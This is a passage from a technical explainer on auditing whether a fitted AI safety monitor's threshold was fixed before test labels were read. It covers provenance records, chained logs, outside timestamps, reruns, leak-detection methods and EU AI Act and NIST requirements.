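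| `resolvedDependencies` | Digests of the calibration set, fitting code and libraries |
| `builder` | The service that ran the fit |
| `metadata` | Start and finish times |

The absence of the test labels from `resolvedDependencies` is only weak evidence that the fit did not read them. SLSA requires only a best effort to complete this list, even at Build Level 3, its highest current level for builds. A script could open the label file without declaring it and still have a valid record. Such omissions are common in ordinary software. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites a study that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects, and a build tool, Rattle, that traces dependencies instead of relying on developers to declare them. A trace of every file the fit opened would give the auditor better evidence than a declared list.

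SLSA Level 3 requires the external parameters to be complete, so they would have to include a threshold that somebody typed in for the run, but the same person could write the number into the fitting code instead. SLSA also assumes that the build service's records are truthful, and it doesn't address organizations that deliberately produce malicious software.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a position paper with no experimental results, proposes signed in-toto records for training language models. These would cover the data and how the run sampled it, the code, software versions, settings, seeds, hardware, times and the digest of the result. A record for a fitted policy should also give the role of each dataset and the digest of the split.

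*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the data a training run was allowed to use, which provenance can establish, from the data it did use, which cryptographic proofs of the training can establish. Trusted hardware can also provide evidence by signing a measurement of the code it has loaded. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines such hardware with public logs and tests the system on two machine-learning pipelines. The auditor then relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the developers. None of these methods can show whether the person who wrote the fitting code had already seen the test labels.

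### An audit of the monitor

The monitor from the earlier examples has ten calibration cases, ten test cases and candidate thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose its log has these six entries, with digests shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | The evaluator records the split and stores the test labels |
| 2 | 09:10 | The fitting account tries to open the labels, and the storage refuses |
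| 3 | 09:30 | The fit returns t = 0.3, in an artifact with digest 7c1e |
| 4 | 09:50 | The developers freeze artifact 7c1e |
| 5 | 10:30 | The evaluator reads the labels for the first time |
| 6 | 10:31 | The evaluator scores artifact 7c1e, with a loss of 6 |

The developers send the digest of entry 4 to a timestamp authority, which signs it at 09:52. They send the digest of entry 6 at 10:35.

The auditor recalculates the chain and compares it with the two signed digests. Both match, so nobody has changed the first four entries since 09:52 or the last two since 10:35. The auditor calculates the artifact's digest, which is 7c1e, and runs the artifact on the test cases. The artifact blocks all ten, including six benign ones, which confirms the loss of 6. Finally, the auditor reruns the fit on a machine that has never held the test labels and gets the same artifact.

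These checks support the claim that the developers fixed the policy before anyone opened the labels, but they leave gaps. Only the 09:52 and 10:35 times come from an outside party, so the developers could have written the first four entries at 09:51. Somebody might also have changed the permissions between the test at 09:10 and the fit at 09:30, so it would be better to run the test inside the fitting job. If entry 5 includes the authority's signed timestamp, nobody could have written it before 09:52, but somebody could still have read the labels earlier without logging it.

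Suppose the log shows that the labels were first read at 09:40, after the fit but before the freeze. The auditor can still conclude that the evaluator scored the frozen artifact and that its loss on these ten cases is 6. But the records no longer show that the labels had no influence on the policy, because somebody could have used them to change it between 09:40 and 09:50.

The digest in entry 3 matches the one recorded at the freeze, which suggests that the policy did not change after the read. But the developers controlled the log until 09:52 and could have rewritten that entry. If an independent operator runs the fitting service and kept its own copy of the result from 09:30, the auditor can conclude that the policy existed before the recorded read. If the read had come before the fit, at 09:20, that copy would not show whether the read had influenced the policy.

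Rerunning the fit can also fail to reveal that someone used the test labels. Suppose somebody reads the labels at 09:40 and then changes the cost of a missed harmful case from 5 to 1. On the calibration set, the costs of the three thresholds become 3, 3 and 2, so the fit returns t = 0.7, the threshold with no errors on the test set. An auditor who reruns this fit will also get 0.7 from the calibration data alone. To catch the change, the auditor needs a copy of the fitting settings that an outside party has held since before 09:40.

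In the log above, the frozen threshold is 0.3, which has the highest test loss of the three, so it is unlikely that anyone used the labels to choose a threshold with a better score. The auditor should also find out what the 09:40 read was for. If the evaluator was only checking for missing labels and told the developers only that none were missing, the read could hardly have influenced the policy. The log should therefore record what information leaves the storage as well as who reads from it.

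The best remedy is a test on cases that did not exist when the developers froze the policy, such as requests that arrive the following week. *HydroJEV* (2026), a study of how to identify cyberattacks and faults in water networks, generates its test cases after freezing each design. If developers generate cases from a random seed, nobody can know the seed until after the freeze, or they could generate the same cases early. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a randomized experiment, timestamped its plan before drawing the random numbers that assigned the conditions.

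### Attempts outside the log

A complete log of one fit doesn't show how many others the developers tried. Fits made and evaluated without the test labels don't compromise the test, so the auditor needs to know only how many policies anyone scored on those labels. An independent evaluator can count these if it holds the only copy of the labels.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) tests whether outside checks can make a small language model's output reliable. Its record counts all 183 attempts by the model in the main experiment, and its system calculated the verdict once and rejected a second request. *HydroJEV* uses a script that will not overwrite its results. This prevents accidental repeats, but anyone who has the labels can copy the script to another folder and run it again, so an evaluator should enforce the one-run limit.

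Public registration can reveal attempts that timestamps alone would not. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) timestamps lists of predictions through the Bitcoin blockchain and keeps them closed until they are judged. Withdrawn lists stay timestamped, and the researchers declare each withdrawal. But only digests are public, so a less honest forecaster could seal ten lists and later open only the one that came true. Publicly registering each list with a number and the forecaster's name would reveal the other nine.

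In *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries*, each freeze records which one it replaces. This makes it hard to remove a version from the middle of the history, but an auditor can't use it to detect a second history that the developers kept private. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) separates five amendments to its plan, made before the data they affected, from four corrections made afterwards. Its program does not start if the files differ from the sealed versions.

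### Audits with less access

Auditors often receive only a report. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed format for evaluations of AI agents, currently produces unsigned reports, which anyone who handles them could edit. Signed reports and hidden answers are planned.

An auditor who has a model's predictions and the correct outcomes can do a little more. Jacobs (2026), in *A prior-free blind detection of information leakage from model predictions*, divides leaks into three types:

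- A miscalibrated leak makes the predicted probabilities disagree with how often the outcome occurs.
- A broad, calibrated leak improves predictions across many cases and keeps the probabilities accurate.
- A deterministic leak gives away the answer almost completely for some group of cases.

Jacobs proves that no calculation on the predictions can distinguish a model with a broad, calibrated leak from an equally good model without one, so the auditor needs outside knowledge of how well any model could do. A deterministic leak is easier to detect because it creates a long run of top-scoring cases that all have the predicted outcome. If even the clearest cases have a 95% chance of the outcome, the top 100 cases from a model without a leak would all have it only 0.6% of the time.

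Jacobs tested the method on UK Biobank health records by adding leaks of known severity, based on patients' other illnesses. The smallest detectable leak measured about 0.007 on the paper's scale, and Jacobs considers smaller ones too weak to alter the conclusions. This limit applies only to that group of patients and that outcome. The abstract gives no false-alarm or miss rates, which an auditor would need before treating a result as evidence of a leak.

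The method is less suited to fitted safety policies. Nearly every reviewer would label some requests harmful, so a classifier fitted without the test labels could also produce a long run of correct top scores. If the clearest cases each have a 99.9% chance of being harmful, the top 100 will all be harmful about 90% of the time. The method also can't detect a leak that affects only the threshold. All three fits of the monitor use the same scores, so the test would give the same result for each.

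The faster version of Korkmaz's permutation test also needs only predictions and outcomes, but its use in an audit is limited because it tends to flag models that have learned real signal without access to the test labels.

Some auditors can send new inputs to the model. *Privacy-Preserving Verification of ML Preprocessing via Model Behavior Indicators* uses this access to check whether developers followed the preprocessing they declared. Its method reached an F1 of at least 75% on three datasets with strong privacy protection on the auditor's data. This is a modest result, because flagging every model as faulty would have given an F1 of 67% if half of them had been faulty.

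A negative result from any of these methods should come with a detection limit. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), on testing trained models for private data, explains that a test of N records with no false alarms has a 95% chance of finding a leak only if about 3/N of the records leak. The same arithmetic applies to spot-checks of fits. If 30 fits chosen at random from a large collection all reproduce correctly, up to about 10% of the collection could still be faulty. This assumes that the check always recognizes a faulty fit, which the auditor can test with planted leaks.

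An auditor can learn much more by rerunning the fit than by examining predictions, but this requires the code and the calibration data. If a rerun on a machine without the test labels produces an identical policy file, the recorded inputs are enough to produce the policy, and the auditor no longer has to trust the developers' list of inputs. If the fit is noisy, the auditor can check whether the frozen policy differs from the reruns by more than the reruns differ from one another.

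A rerun with the same settings cannot show why the developers chose them, as the changed cost in the monitor example illustrates. Trying other settings can help. For example, an auditor can compare the developers' random seed with 20 others. If the developers chose their seed without looking at test scores, it has only about a 5% chance of giving the best score, so they should explain their choice if it does.

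### Legal and standards requirements

Neither the EU AI Act nor the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, requires developers to prove that they kept test labels out of fitting. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, they would cover a fitted safety policy only if it is part of such a system.

The EU AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on the market or into service. Article 10 requires suitable governance of training, validation and testing data, including how developers collect and label them. It doesn't specify who may read the test labels or when. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically during operation. Such a log might record a safety monitor's alarms, but it need not record how the developers chose the alarm threshold.

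Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation to describe the testing procedures and data, and to include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It does not require chained logs, outside timestamps or a list of unsuccessful attempts.

NIST's framework is guidance recommending that software producers archive each release, keep provenance data, and give customers a way to check that files are intact. A 2024 companion document on AI models adds that organizations should protect training and testing data from unauthorized access and changes. The organization decides who is authorized, so it could let a fitting process read the test labels and still follow this recommendation. SLSA describes itself as a way to measure progress toward compliance with the framework, and suggests that customers can require SLSA in their contracts. A customer who wants evidence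 of label independence could likewise write the six claims and their records into the contract.
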